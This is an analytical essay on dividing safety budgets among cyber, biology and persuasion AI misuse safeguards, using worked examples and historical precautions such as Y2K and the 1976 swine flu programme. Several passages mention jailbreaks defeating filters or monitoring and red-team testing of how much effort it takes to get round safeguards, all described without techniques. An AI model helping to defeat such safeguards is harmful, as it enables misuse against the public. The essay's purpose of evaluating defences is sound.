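How easy a safeguard is to reverse should depend on what would happen if someone reversed it for the wrong reason. For a filter on everyday coding requests, the developer can reasonably keep full control and change the settings whenever the evidence changes. In biology, developers should be free to tighten a safeguard at once but should need agreement from someone outside the company to loosen it. An outside reviewer with no sales to protect could ask what share of harmful requests the looser version misses, and refuse if the developer doesn't have the figure. The reviewer needs a deadline for answering. Otherwise the safeguard would become hard to change,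 like the shoe rule, because whoever approved a change would be blamed for it.

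## Dividing a budget among cyber, biology and persuasion

When a developer narrows a filter or a government lets an outdated programme expire, it has to decide which other safeguards to spend the freed money on. The domain with the largest possible loss may be the wrong choice, and so may the domain where AI is improving fastest, because neither fact shows how much harm the next pound would prevent.

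Suppose that biological misuse has an expected loss of £500 million a year and persuasion £20 million. Many people already work on biology, so another £1 million would cut its loss by only 0.1%, or £500,000. Few people work on persuasion, so the same £1 million would cut its loss by 10%, or £2 million. This £1 million should go to persuasion, although the expected loss from biology is 25 times as large. As persuasion receives more money, each further £1 million prevents less loss, until it would do as much good in biology. The budget is best divided when the last pound spent in each domain prevents the same expected loss.

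### Sixteen units of money

An invented example shows how the rule works. A planner has 16 units of money, and in each domain

expected loss = weight ÷ spending.

Each domain's weight is the loss that would remain if it received one unit of spending. The planner puts the weight at 36 for cyber, 49 for biology and 9 for persuasion. Doubling the spending in a domain halves its loss, so each extra unit prevents less loss than the one before.

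An extra unit of spending prevents a loss of about weight ÷ spending². This is equal across domains when spending is proportional to the square root of the weight. The square roots are 6, 7 and 3, which add up to the budget of 16, so those are the amounts to spend. The losses are then 36/6 = 6, 49/7 = 7 and 9/3 = 3, a total of 16, and the last unit prevents a loss of about 1 in each domain.

Dividing the money equally among the domains would lose 17.6. Dividing it in proportion to the weights would lose the same amount, because biology would get too much and persuasion too little. Under the square-root rule, a domain that is four times as dangerous gets only twice as much money. Similarly, if the cyber threat grew quickly and its weight doubled to 72, its best share would rise only from 6 to about 7.3.

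Suppose the forecast was wrong and persuasion's true weight is 36. The table gives the losses and the largest regret for three ways of dividing the money.

| Spending on cyber, biology, persuasion | Loss if persuasion's weight is 9 | Loss if it is 36 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 3 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 2.4 |
| 5.05, 5.9, 5.05 | 17.2 | 22.6 | 1.2 |
| 6, 6, 4 | 16.4 | 23.2 | 0.6 |

Moving one unit from biology to persuasion loses about 0.4 more than the best split if the original forecast was right, and about 0.6 more if it was wrong. This precaution adds little loss whichever forecast is more likely. The split with the smallest worst-case regret gives about 5.5 units to cyber, 6.4 to biology and 4.1 to persuasion. It loses 0.4 more than the best split in either case, so moving one unit is nearly as good.

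A planner who has a probability for each weight can use the average weight, because the loss is proportional to the weight. If 9 and 36 are equally likely, the average is 22.5 and persuasion should get about 4.3 units.

Small mistakes in dividing the budget cause little loss, but leaving a domain with almost nothing causes much more. With half a unit of budget, the loss in persuasion would be 18 under the original forecast and 72 under the revised one.

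### What the formula assumes

That result depends on how quickly harm falls as spending rises. Suppose every 4 units halve a domain's loss, and the weights are the losses with no spending at all. The best split is then about 7.1 for cyber, 8.9 for biology and nothing for persuasion. The total loss is 30.0, compared with 32.6 for the split of 6, 7 and 3. Persuasion gets nothing because the first unit spent on it would prevent less loss than the last unit spent on either of the others.

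That steadier decline may better describe some security work. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses a team that repeatedly tests an AI system and repairs the weaknesses it finds. The chance that a given weakness is still open falls by at least a fixed proportion with each round of testing, if every weakness has some chance of being found, repairs work and later updates don't undo them. Nobody has measured the curve for whole domains, so a planner should try more than one shape before cutting off a domain's funding.

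The formula also includes only monetary costs, although a biology filter also blocks legitimate research. If each unit spent on biology blocked legitimate work worth 0.5, the best split among cyber, biology and persuasion would shift from 6, 7 and 3 to about 6.6, 6.1 and 3.3. Spending on patches or better laboratory tests has few such side effects, so it would not need this correction.

Another assumption is that the planner can express every loss in the same unit. Murray and colleagues' method would help, because it gives risks numerical values that people can compare across domains and with risks in other industries. They use US dollars for cyber, but acknowledge that there is little data on harm that AI has already caused, which makes such estimates hard to check. They also don't claim that the method covers diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption to jobs, and some harm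 from persuasion may be of that kind.

The best split depends mostly on the loss assumed for biology, which is very uncertain. The invented six-month losses used earlier were £36 million for cyber, £12 million for persuasion and £5 million to £5 billion for biology. With those figures as weights, biology's best share of the budget would be 19% at the bottom of its range and 88% at the top. Taking square roots narrows the thousandfold range for biology to about thirtyfold, which is still too wide to settle its share.

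The formula also leaves out what others spend, although a domain's loss depends on total spending. Suppose others already spend 2 units on cyber, 10 on biology and 1 on persuasion, and a foundation has 3 units to give. Biology already has more than its best share of the total, so the foundation should give it nothing, even though it has the largest weight. It should give 2 units to cyber and 1 to persuasion.

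Finally, the size of the budget may be wrong. If the planner measures losses and spending in the same unit, the original budget of 16 is right, because the last unit spent prevents a loss of 1. With persuasion's weight at 36, the last unit would prevent a loss of 1.4, and the budget should grow to 19. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the model's scenarios. That figure covers AI's threat to human survival, not misuse alone, and it does not show how to divide the money.

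### When spreading the money fails

Some safeguards do nothing until they reach a minimum size. A rule for checking synthetic DNA orders achieves little if most suppliers stay outside it, because buyers can go to those suppliers instead. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, finds that one standard rule for deciding under uncertainty always recommends a split when the best policy is unclear, but only if there are no large fixed costs or moral objections to treating people differently.

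A foundation with £6 million might face these choices, again with invented figures:

| Project | Minimum cost | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on DNA orders | £4 million | £20 million |
| Patching team for hospitals | £3 million | £9 million |
| Laboratory for detecting fake accounts | £2 million | £5 million |

Giving each area £2 million would pay for only the laboratory and prevent £5 million of loss. The foundation would do better to leave cyber to someone else and fund the DNA checks and the laboratory, which together prevent £25 million. If its budget fell to £5 million, it should fund only the DNA checks, and the laboratory would lose all its money even though nothing about persuasion had changed.

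Testing bodies face the same problem. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the operating budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main hub for assessing advanced AI, at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year. IFP is campaigning for the increase, and its estimate covers all the readiness work the government has assigned to CAISI. If a useful testing team in one domain cost $6 million, a $15 million budget could pay for two teams, leaving one domain neglected, or three teams that were all too small.

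In a related result, Majumdar and Chavan find that a defender's best budget may pay for finding weaknesses before attackers do, repairing damage faster after a break-in, both or neither, depending on the costs. Faster repair can shorten a break-in without making it less likely, so a planner who counts only break-ins would undervalue repair.

Spreading the budget also fails when the forecasts for all three domains are wrong together. An investor who owns shares in an umbrella maker and an ice-cream company has some protection against the weather, but none against a recession that hurts both. Similarly, a single improvement in general reasoning could make AI models better at hacking, virology and persuasion at the same time.

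Suppose that all three weights turn out to be four times as large as the planner thought. The best split of the 16 units is still 6, 7 and 3, but the loss is 64 instead of 16. Rearranging those units would not reduce the loss, but doubling the budget to 32 units would halve it to 32.

Shared errors also make simultaneous emergencies much more likely. Suppose each domain has a 10% chance of becoming dangerous this year. If the three risks are independent, the chance that all three domains become dangerous is 0.1%. But if half of each domain's 10% comes from a general advance that would make all three dangerous at once, and the rest is independent, that chance is about 5%, or 50 times as high. A government that plans to borrow its cyber experts for a biological emergency should check that its plan would still work if a cyber emergency happened at the same time.

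Shah and colleagues describe one way such an advance could happen. They find it plausible that AI systems will automate research and development, including research on AI, so that progress feeds on itself and leaves developers very little time to notice and react to new problems. They also assume that AI abilities won't make large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort behind them. A planner who accepts both assumptions would get some warning from tracking those inputs, even if the advance took little time. Shah and colleagues therefore concentrate on protections that developers could add quickly to current methods of building AI.

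The risks in the three domains are unlikely to rise exactly together. When AI reaches a given test score is likely to depend heavily on general AI progress. How long AI then takes to give attackers real help depends on obstacles specific to each domain, such as defended networks, the need for laboratory skill and the difficulty of getting voters' attention. Splitting the budget protects against surprises in these delays, but only a bigger or more flexible budget protects against a surprise in general progress.

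### Splitting without agreed probabilities

People often can't agree on how likely each outcome is, or even on which outcomes are possible. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the harms of the most advanced AI are harder to analyse than ordinary uncertain events, because nobody can list them all. It recommends that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that another then estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. This can add outcomes to the list, but the estimates are still guesses.

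*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) describes a way to divide people between two policies without using probabilities. Manski imagines a fatal disease, "x-pox", with two proposed treatments. Exactly one works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save everyone or nobody, while one that gives each treatment to half the population is certain to save half. Manski considers either choice reasonable. The case for splitting is stronger if a second wave of infections is coming, because the first wave shows which treatment works.

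The method needs only a best and a worst case for the new policy. Suppose that a government protects hospitals with an established security programme, which would prevent £6 million of loss a year if every hospital used it. A new programme that uses AI to find and patch flaws might prevent as little as £2 million or as much as £12 million. Manski's formula for the share of hospitals that should get the new programme is

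share = (best case − established result) ÷ (best case − worst case) = (12 − 6) ÷ (12 − 2) = 60%.

If the new programme is excellent, the 40% of hospitals without it miss 0.4 × £6 million = £2.4 million of protection. If it is poor, the 60% with it lose 0.6 × £4 million = £2.4 million. The formula makes these two regrets equal, and any other share would make one of them larger. A government that looked only at the worst case would never try the new programme, because it would then provide £2 million of protection, compared with £6 million from the alternative.

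The share changes as evidence arrives. If a year's results narrow the range to between £5 million and £9 million, the share rises to 75%. Manski gives a similar example of a summer programme for school pupils, whose full effect takes four years to emerge. The programme starts with 32.5% of the pupils, and the share rises each year, to 40%, 50%, 70% and then 100%. Ordinary trials usually give the new option to only a small part of the population, and then to everyone or nobody. Manski's approach treats each group as well as present knowledge allows, so it doesn't sacrifice this year's hospitals to benefit next year's.

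The method's weakness is that it relies on the best and worst cases, so people will argue about the best case instead of about probabilities. If an enthusiast persuades the government that the new programme might prevent £100 million of loss, its share jumps from 60% to 96%, however unlikely that result is.

Splitting is also impossible for some dangers, as Manski acknowledges. Governments can set different carbon emission rules for different households, but every household shares the same climate. Similarly, if a government required checks at only half of the firms that sell synthetic DNA, a pathogen ordered from an unchecked firm could still infect everyone. A sensible government would apply the checks everywhere and diversify among kinds of defence, such as DNA checks, vaccines and clean air. Splitting suits hospitals better, since an attack on one usually leaves most of the others running,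 but officials would have to explain to patients why only one of two similar hospitals got the better protection.

### General and specific safeguards

A planner who doesn't know which domain will become dangerous first can buy general safeguards, such as account monitoring or incident response, which help in all three. The table compares some of these with safeguards specific to one domain.

| Safeguard | Where it helps | Main weakness |
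|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of accounts on a developer's own service | All three domains | Useless once the weights are public |
| Protection of weights against theft | All three domains | Useless if a rival publishes a similar model |
| Incident response team | All three domains | Starts after the harm has begun |
| Patching of old software | Cyber | Slow, because many owners must install the patches |
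| Checks on DNA orders | Biology | Weak if some suppliers do not take part |
| Detection of fake accounts | Persuasion, and some fraud | Slow to help people already deceived |

The budget example shows when a general safeguard is worth buying. Suppose a unit spent on account monitoring would cut the remaining loss in every domain by 7%.

| Where the next unit goes | Loss prevented if persuasion's weight is 9 | Loss prevented if it is 36 |
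|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Biology | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Persuasion | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| General safeguard | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Monitoring, the general safeguard, is slightly better when the forecast is right. When the forecast is wrong, monitoring is better than further spending on cyber or biology, but much worse than spending directly on the neglected domain. If monitoring cut losses by only 5%, it would prevent losses of 0.8 under the original forecast, and the planner would do better to buy a specific safeguard.

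The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommends building three general capacities in government: awareness of what AI can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and incident response. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic case for the same kind of preparation. Jackson argues that accidents and misuse will keep happening, so countries that handle them well could end up ahead of countries that merely built the most advanced AI first. That favours general safeguards, because a response team that deals with frequent small incidents gets practice before a large one.

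Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* deals with AI that automates AI research, but its test for policies is useful here too. Under this test, a measure should impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risk proves unlikely. An incident team passes because it also handles ordinary crime, while a classifier for one family of viruses is useful only if that danger arrives.

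General safeguards can fail in all three domains at once, for example when a jailbreak defeats a shared monitoring system, and the 7% figure doesn't reflect this drawback. A general team may also lack the knowledge to recognise misuse. Account monitoring exposed the GTG-1002 spying campaign, but it would take a toxin specialist to judge whether someone redesigning venom is looking for a painkiller.

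Limits on who can use a model are also general, but they become less useful over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls once someone has demonstrated it, so that more people find it worth acquiring. If, for example, the cost halved every year, a measure that doubled it for an attacker would delay them by one year, and a measure that raised it tenfold would delay them by just over three. The planner should use that time to put in place defences that still work afterwards, such as patched software.

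In *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, Ben_N (2026) would start with specific measures in biology, because someone who wants to make a pathogen still has to order DNA, obtain equipment and handle controlled materials, and officials can watch those steps whether the AI model is open or closed. Ben_N also warns that when a company withholds its best models but keeps using them internally, the public gets less warning of what AI can do. This is a forum post by a self-described outsider, but the reasoning is sound as long as the dangerous steps stay slow and visible. Ben_N concedes that the argument would fail if these steps became cheap, quick and hard to detect.

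Some defences specific to one area don't depend on predicting how AI will help an attacker. RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense*, published in November 2025, examines how the United States could protect people from three catastrophic pathogens before vaccines arrive. The options include respirators, cleaner indoor air and detectors that work without the pathogen being identified in advance. These would also help in a natural epidemic or after a laboratory accident, so within biology they work like general safeguards, but they would not protect against cyberattacks.

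### Holding some money back

A planner can also leave part of the budget uncommitted until the danger becomes clearer, but that money protects nobody in the meantime.

Suppose that persuasion's weight is equally likely to be 9 or 36, and that the planner will find out which at some point during the year. If they commit all 16 units on the first day, the best split has an average loss of 19.7. They could instead commit 5.05 units to cyber, 5.9 to biology and 3 to persuasion, and hold back about 2. Until they learn the weight, no domain has more protection than it would have had under the first split, and losses run at an average yearly rate of 22.9. Once they learn it, the reserve is just enough to reach the best split for either weight, and the average yearly rate falls to 19.3. Holding back the reserve lowers the year's average loss only if the planner learns the weight within the first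 five or six weeks.

This is an argument against large reserves in annual budgets, because next year's budget already serves as one. Reserves make more sense alongside long commitments. If the money were tied up for five years, a reserve would be worthwhile even if the news took about six months to arrive. A reserve can also pay for defence against a danger that nobody listed. The formula leaves out this benefit because it gives money only to domains that already have a weight.

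A planner can reduce the downside of waiting by using the reserve in the meantime. For example, it could pay for analysts who monitor accounts in all three domains and can move to one when needed. The planner should also decide in advance what evidence would justify releasing the money. Otherwise officials may spend it on whatever is in the news, or lose it to another department at the end of the year because it looks unused.

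### Where companies and regulators put persuasion

Developers and regulators divide their attention by listing the dangers they will test for. Three lists published in 2025 agree on cyber and biology but differ on persuasion.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the abilities the company tracks and the safeguards it needs before release. The revised version kept biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a category must pose a risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The risk must also be measurable, and the harm must be either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

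By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It was concerned that models could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so contribute to severe harm. The company said the addition built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. Its reasoning implies that persuasion could in principle meet a severity test similar to OpenAI's.

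The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act itself mentions disinformation and threats to democratic values among the risks from powerful models, which gave a legal reason to include manipulation in the code whether or not it could kill anyone. OpenAI signed, so it must consider manipulation under the code, although its own framework no longer tracks that risk. Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover all four of the code's risks but have tested it extensively only in cyber.

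The disagreement is partly about evidence. AI is more persuasive than skilled people in a single conversation, but most of the effect faded within ten months. Someone who expects campaigns to repeat these conversations will worry more than someone who expects the effect to fade. Ben_N doubts that persuasion could be catastrophic without something like mind control.

The lists also serve different purposes. A severity test is a reasonable way to decide which dangers justify delaying a model's release, because a delay affects every user, but it is a poor way to divide a budget. A danger too mild to stop a release may still be the one where the next pound prevents the most harm. OpenAI, for example, continued to investigate and ban covert influence operations after it removed persuasion from the framework. A company that stopped spending on a danger because it was removed from a list would be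 making the mistake in the opening example, with its £500 million and £20 million risks.

### What must be true for a safeguard to repay its cost

Planners can avoid some of these arguments by working backwards from the cost. RAND's page on terrorism and related threats, *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, describes an October 2025 report on what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. This approach suits people who disagree about a probability but agree on its lower limit.

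The arithmetic is simple for one safeguard at a time. In this invented example, a serious misuse incident would cost £2 billion.

| Approach | Yearly cost | Share of the loss it would avoid | Yearly chance of an incident needed to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention, such as a filter | £60 million | 50% | 6% |
| Mitigation, such as backup systems in hospitals | £30 million | 20% | 7.5% |
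| Response, such as an emergency team | £10 million | 10% | 5% |

If everyone accepts that the chance is at least 8%, each approach appears to pay for itself when assessed alone, but their benefits overlap. At 8%, the expected loss is £160 million a year, and the preventive filter halves it for a net gain of £20 million. Backup systems would then avoid only 20% of the remaining £80 million, or £16 million, at a cost of £30 million. The emergency team would avoid £8 million at a cost of £10 million. Neither is therefore worth its cost once the filter is in place.

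The conclusion changes if the filter can fail suddenly. If a new jailbreak defeats it, the expected loss returns to £160 million a year, and the backup systems and the team are worth their cost again, at least until someone repairs the filter. A planner who thinks such a failure is likely should pay for a second layer, preferably one that the same jailbreak would not defeat.

### What public budgets reveal

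Public figures give little idea of how funders divide their money among cyber, biology and persuasion. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab has pledges of up to £300 million, OpenAI's $10 million in credits is for cyber defence, and CAISI's $15 million covers general work on advanced AI. These amounts were announced by different organisations for single programmes over different periods, so they aren't shares of one budget. They also don't show that biology gets more money than cyber, because governments and companies spend heavily on ordinary cybersecurity, which protects against attacks with and without AI.

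A useful account would list each funder's spending on cyber, biology, persuasion and general safeguards, and how much loss it expected the last portion of spending in each category to prevent. Other funders could then see which domain was short of money, as the foundation with 3 units did. The estimates would be rough guesses, but a funder that published them could later compare them with what happened.

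## Finding out afterwards which mistake was made

A funder that records how much loss it expects a safeguard to prevent still has to find out whether the safeguard prevented it. This is hard because no attack happens when a safeguard works, and none happens when the danger never existed. In what is called the preparedness paradox, good preparation removes the evidence that anyone needed it. Users complain as soon as a filter blocks them, but people who were spared an attack don't know it.

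A quiet year is therefore much stronger evidence where there was no safeguard. Suppose a planner sees an even chance that a danger is real. If it is real, a year without the safeguard would stay quiet one time in five, and a year with it nine times in ten. If it isn't real, every year is quiet. After one quiet year, the chance that the danger is real becomes

- without the safeguard: (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%;
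- with the safeguard: (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

The planner has learned almost nothing from the protected year and a lot from the unprotected one, but learning from the unprotected year meant exposing people to the danger.

A decision is bad if the evidence available at the time counted against it, so a planner who later learns that the danger was imaginary can't conclude from that alone that the decision to prepare was bad. Three older precautions are documented well enough to tell bad decisions from reasonable ones that turned out badly.

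### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. In a November 1999 US Commerce Department report, *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, Brown and Campbell estimated that American businesses and public agencies had spent about $100 billion, or $365 per resident, on finding and fixing the fault. Worldwide estimates range from about $300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to as much as $500 billion. Very little went wrong anywhere on 1 January 2000.

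In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the economist Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His main evidence is that Italy and Eastern Europe had no notable failures. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians worked only on critical systems, while Eastern European countries did almost nothing. Defenders of the spending reply that these places depended less on computers, and The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that developing countries were more used to coping when things go wrong. Quiggin accepts the point about computers for very poor countries but not for Italy, where computers were widely used. He also points out that if old code was the danger, the countries with the oldest machines should have suffered most.

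Others suggest that countries that did little borrowed solutions from those that did a lot. Quiggin answers that Australia could then have borrowed them too. That answer works for one country but not for all of them at once, because someone had to develop the solutions.

Some of the faults were real. The NZ Herald reports that a New Zealand hospital found errors in its automatic intravenous drug drips. Quiggin preferred to repair most systems only after they failed, but he made an exception for a few critical ones, which surely include drug drips.

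The timing of the spending is a fairer test than the outcome. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to raise the alarm, estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999 and only 10% on 1 January 2000. Yet nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999. Large organisations had already repaired theirs, so the preparedness paradox could explain their quiet year. But many badly prepared organisations had also started their 2000 financial year without serious trouble, and Brown and Campbell noted that most firms had already met faults and found them temporary and fixable.

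Checking critical systems in the mid-1990s was therefore reasonable, even if most of them would have been fine. Continuing to hunt for every minor fault in late 1999 looks like a bad decision. Quiggin has a stake in this verdict because he was one of the few sceptics in the Australian press before 2000, but that also means he can't have formed it with hindsight.

Australia's precautions cost an estimated A$12 billion. The government's final account of them was 17 pages long and, according to Quiggin, did not compare costs with benefits.

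### 45 million vaccinations in ten weeks

In February 1976 doctors found a flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It had infected more than 200 of them. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes what followed. Sencer was then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency.

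The government's advisers knew that people under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. They also saw that, unlike in earlier pandemics, there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. But manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, as they did each year, which would have stopped production for several months. A memo of 13 March set out four options, from leaving the matter to the market to vaccinating everyone. It recommended vaccinating everyone, on the grounds that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Congress approved $137 million for this.

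The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and the epidemic never came. Its monitoring system picked up cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Early figures suggested it was about seven times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer.

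The programme involved at least three decisions, though critics called all of it a fiasco. Making the vaccine was reasonable, since the supply of roosters meant production had to start then or wait several months, and $137 million was small compared with the cost of a pandemic. Stopping was also reasonable, because even a small risk from the vaccine outweighed protection against a virus that nobody could find.

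Starting the injections is harder to defend. One adviser had proposed making and storing the vaccine. By October, when vaccination began, eight months had passed without a confirmed case outside Fort Dix. In 1918, widespread outbreaks had followed the first one within about five months. Nobody had yet been vaccinated, so the vaccine could not explain the lack of cases, which was evidence that the threat was smaller than feared.

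There was also an argument for starting at once. At 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating 200 million would have taken 44 weeks, far longer than a flu epidemic takes to cross a country. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Edwin Kilbourne, a flu researcher who pressed for the programme, still defends immediate vaccination as the best reading of the science at the time. Sencer and Millar concede that the decision deserves "serious question and debate", but argue that overreaction is the better error when lives are at stake. They call the risk of unnecessary cost minimal. The financial risk was minimal, but the vaccine may have paralysed some people, and the programme damaged public confidence in later vaccines.

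### Masks that nobody replaced

The supply of protective equipment before 2020 is an example of the opposite mistake. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the US government's emergency store of medical supplies, the Strategic National Stockpile, gave out 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that block most airborne particles. The manufacturers' trade group urged the government to restock at once, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*, but the government didn't. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) reports that the stockpile held 12.6 million in December 2019. Australia's reserve of masks also fell, from 40 million in 2009 to 12 million in January 2020, according to *At the Epicenter of COVID-19*.

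The CDC had foreseen the need for masks. *Development, manufacturing, and preliminary validation of a reusable half-face respirator* cites a CDC modelling study from 2015, which estimated that a respiratory pandemic would require between 1.7 and 7.3 billion disposable masks, more than 30 times what the country held.

The stockpile's managers made a defensible choice given their budget. They had about $600 million a year and put lifesaving drugs and equipment first, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020). GAO found that about three-quarters of the money for supplies in fiscal years 2015 to 2021, excluding Covid relief, went to anthrax and smallpox. No commercial market supplies treatments for those diseases, whereas hospitals can normally buy masks from a wholesaler.

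The worse decision was made at a higher level. GAO found that the health department's yearly reviews listed the gaps in the stockpile without ranking them or estimating the cost of filling them. Officials also admitted that their budget requests had not always reflected what the stockpile needed. Congress was therefore setting the budget without knowing how much risk it was accepting.

Britain had built its stockpile of protective equipment for flu, and the stockpile held no gowns and two weeks' worth or less of most items, according to the National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). Expert advisers had recommended adding gowns and visors in June 2019, as the BBC's *Covid* reports. That was only seven months before the pandemic, so the lack of gowns shows little about whether officials would have acted on the advice. Between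 February and July 2020 the government spent £12.5 billion on 32 billion items that would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices.

Even so, on price alone, Britain should not have stored all 32 billion items. Replacing them every ten years would have cost £250 million a year. If storage and other running costs took a third of the total budget, roughly the share in the American stockpile, the total would have been £375 million a year. By the earlier rule for when to act, the stockpile repays its cost only if the yearly chance of such a pandemic is above £375 million ÷ £12.5 billion, or 3%. The world has had about two pandemics as severe as Covid in a century, or about 2% a year.

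The calculation leaves out infections, and counting them would lower the 3%. By the time the National Audit Office reported, British employers had linked 8,152 cases and 126 deaths among health and care workers to exposure at work, although better equipment would not have prevented all of them.

A plan for buying quickly would have cost far less than a full stockpile, and the failure to have one is easier to condemn. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* calls the UK's governments "wholly unprepared" to speed up emergency purchasing. The health department had redesigned its central buying system in 2018 and given it targets for saving money, but none for keeping supplies flowing in a crisis.

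### Four tests

Comparing protected and unprotected places, as Quiggin did, is the most direct test. It works only if the places faced similar danger and didn't share protection. Deliberate attackers can also distort the comparison by moving to easier targets. Say 500 hospitals get better defences and 500 don't, and each group had 20 break-ins the year before. This year the protected hospitals have 10 and the others have 30. The programme seems to have prevented 20 break-ins, but the total is still 40, so the attackers may have moved from one group to the other. A planner has to compare the total with earlier years as well as one group with the other.

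A developer can also review a sample of its filter's decisions. If reviewers read 500 blocked requests and judge 460 harmless, about 92% of blocks are mistakes, give or take two or three percentage points. Finding harmful requests that the filter missed is much harder. If 20 of every million allowed requests are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain none of them about four times in five. Testers therefore have to send harmful requests themselves and count how many get through, which tests the filter only against tricks they know.

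Counting attempts as well as successes distinguishes a strong defence from an absent danger. Five break-ins leave the same number of victims whether there were five attempts or 5,000, but only in the second case is the defence worth keeping. If no attempts are recorded, the danger may be absent, the safeguard may have put attackers off, or monitoring may be inadequate.

The other test is to write down the forecast, the reasons and the rejected options before acting. Critics can still argue about the 1976 decision on its merits because of the memo. A written record also lets a planner check many forecasts together. Suppose a planner takes precautions against 60 separate dangers, each with a forecast chance of 5%, and all 60 precautions prove unnecessary. If the forecasts were accurate, the chance of that would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the planner has probably been overestimating the danger.

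### The same tests on AI safeguards

The table sorts the information needed to test one AI safeguard in each domain. Its last column lists facts that a single company can't observe, because they concern what people do elsewhere.

| Safeguard | Published | Held by companies | Out of any one company's sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on help with exploits | Changes in how often the filter steps in, and some results of attempts to defeat it | The blocked requests, and the full results of tests with harmful requests | Whether blocked attackers succeeded with another model, and how much time defenders lost |
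| Limit on virology help | Changes in how often the filter steps in, and a few described cases | The blocked requests, and the share of harmful ones that get through | Whether a blocked user meant harm, and which research people abandoned |
| Detection of fake accounts | Numbers of accounts suspended, and descriptions of some campaigns | The evidence for each suspension, and users' appeals | Campaigns that nobody detected, and their effect on opinion |

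In cyber, a planner could in principle use all four tests. Attacks are frequent enough to compare protected and unprotected organisations, and companies can count attempts from the traces in their logs. But comparing Anthropic's public Fable models with the less restricted Mythos models would not be fair, because Anthropic vets Mythos users. A low rate of misuse among them may reflect the vetting rather than a lack of danger.

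Comparing groups doesn't work in biology because neither group is likely to suffer an epidemic. The best available measure is the number of attempts, but Anthropic could not establish intent in any of its five published cases, so this count is uncertain too. The planner has to rely on tests with planted requests, laboratory trials and the written forecast. The published reductions in blocked requests on Fable 5 are little help, because they leave out harmful requests that the safeguards missed.

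In persuasion, the hardest number to find is how many campaigns go unnoticed, which is also why the quiet 2024 elections remain ambiguous. Ecologists have a method for counting fish that could help. Two teams search the same platform for fake accounts without sharing results. Suppose one finds 200, the other finds 150, and 60 accounts are on both lists. The second team found 60 of the first team's 200, or 30%, so its 150 are probably about 30% of the total, which gives

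total = 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500.

Together the teams found 290, so an estimated 210 remain hidden. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will miss the best-disguised accounts. The estimate is still more useful than a count of suspensions, which rises both when there are more fake accounts and when the platform searches harder.

AI developers could also check for failing safeguards without waiting for victims. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a hypothetical developer that pays testers to get round its safeguards and records how much effort they need. The developer combines that figure with what it knows about the AI's abilities and the likely threats to estimate how far the safeguards would discourage real attackers. AISI suggests repeating the measurement after release, for example by offering rewards for new jailbreaks. If testers needed 40 hours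 in January and need two in June, the safeguard is failing even if nobody has reported an attack. The least reliable step is predicting attackers' behaviour from testers' hours, since a state agency may not mind working for 40 hours.

AISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre and Anthropic's external testers already check how hard safeguards are to defeat. An auditor of false positives would need more sensitive data, in the form of a random sample of ordinary users' blocked requests, and specialists able to judge them. GovAI has pointed out that the field has no agreed way to compare biology safeguards. Until auditors use the same definition of a harmless request, two companies could report false positive rates of 2% and 10% for filters that behave identically.

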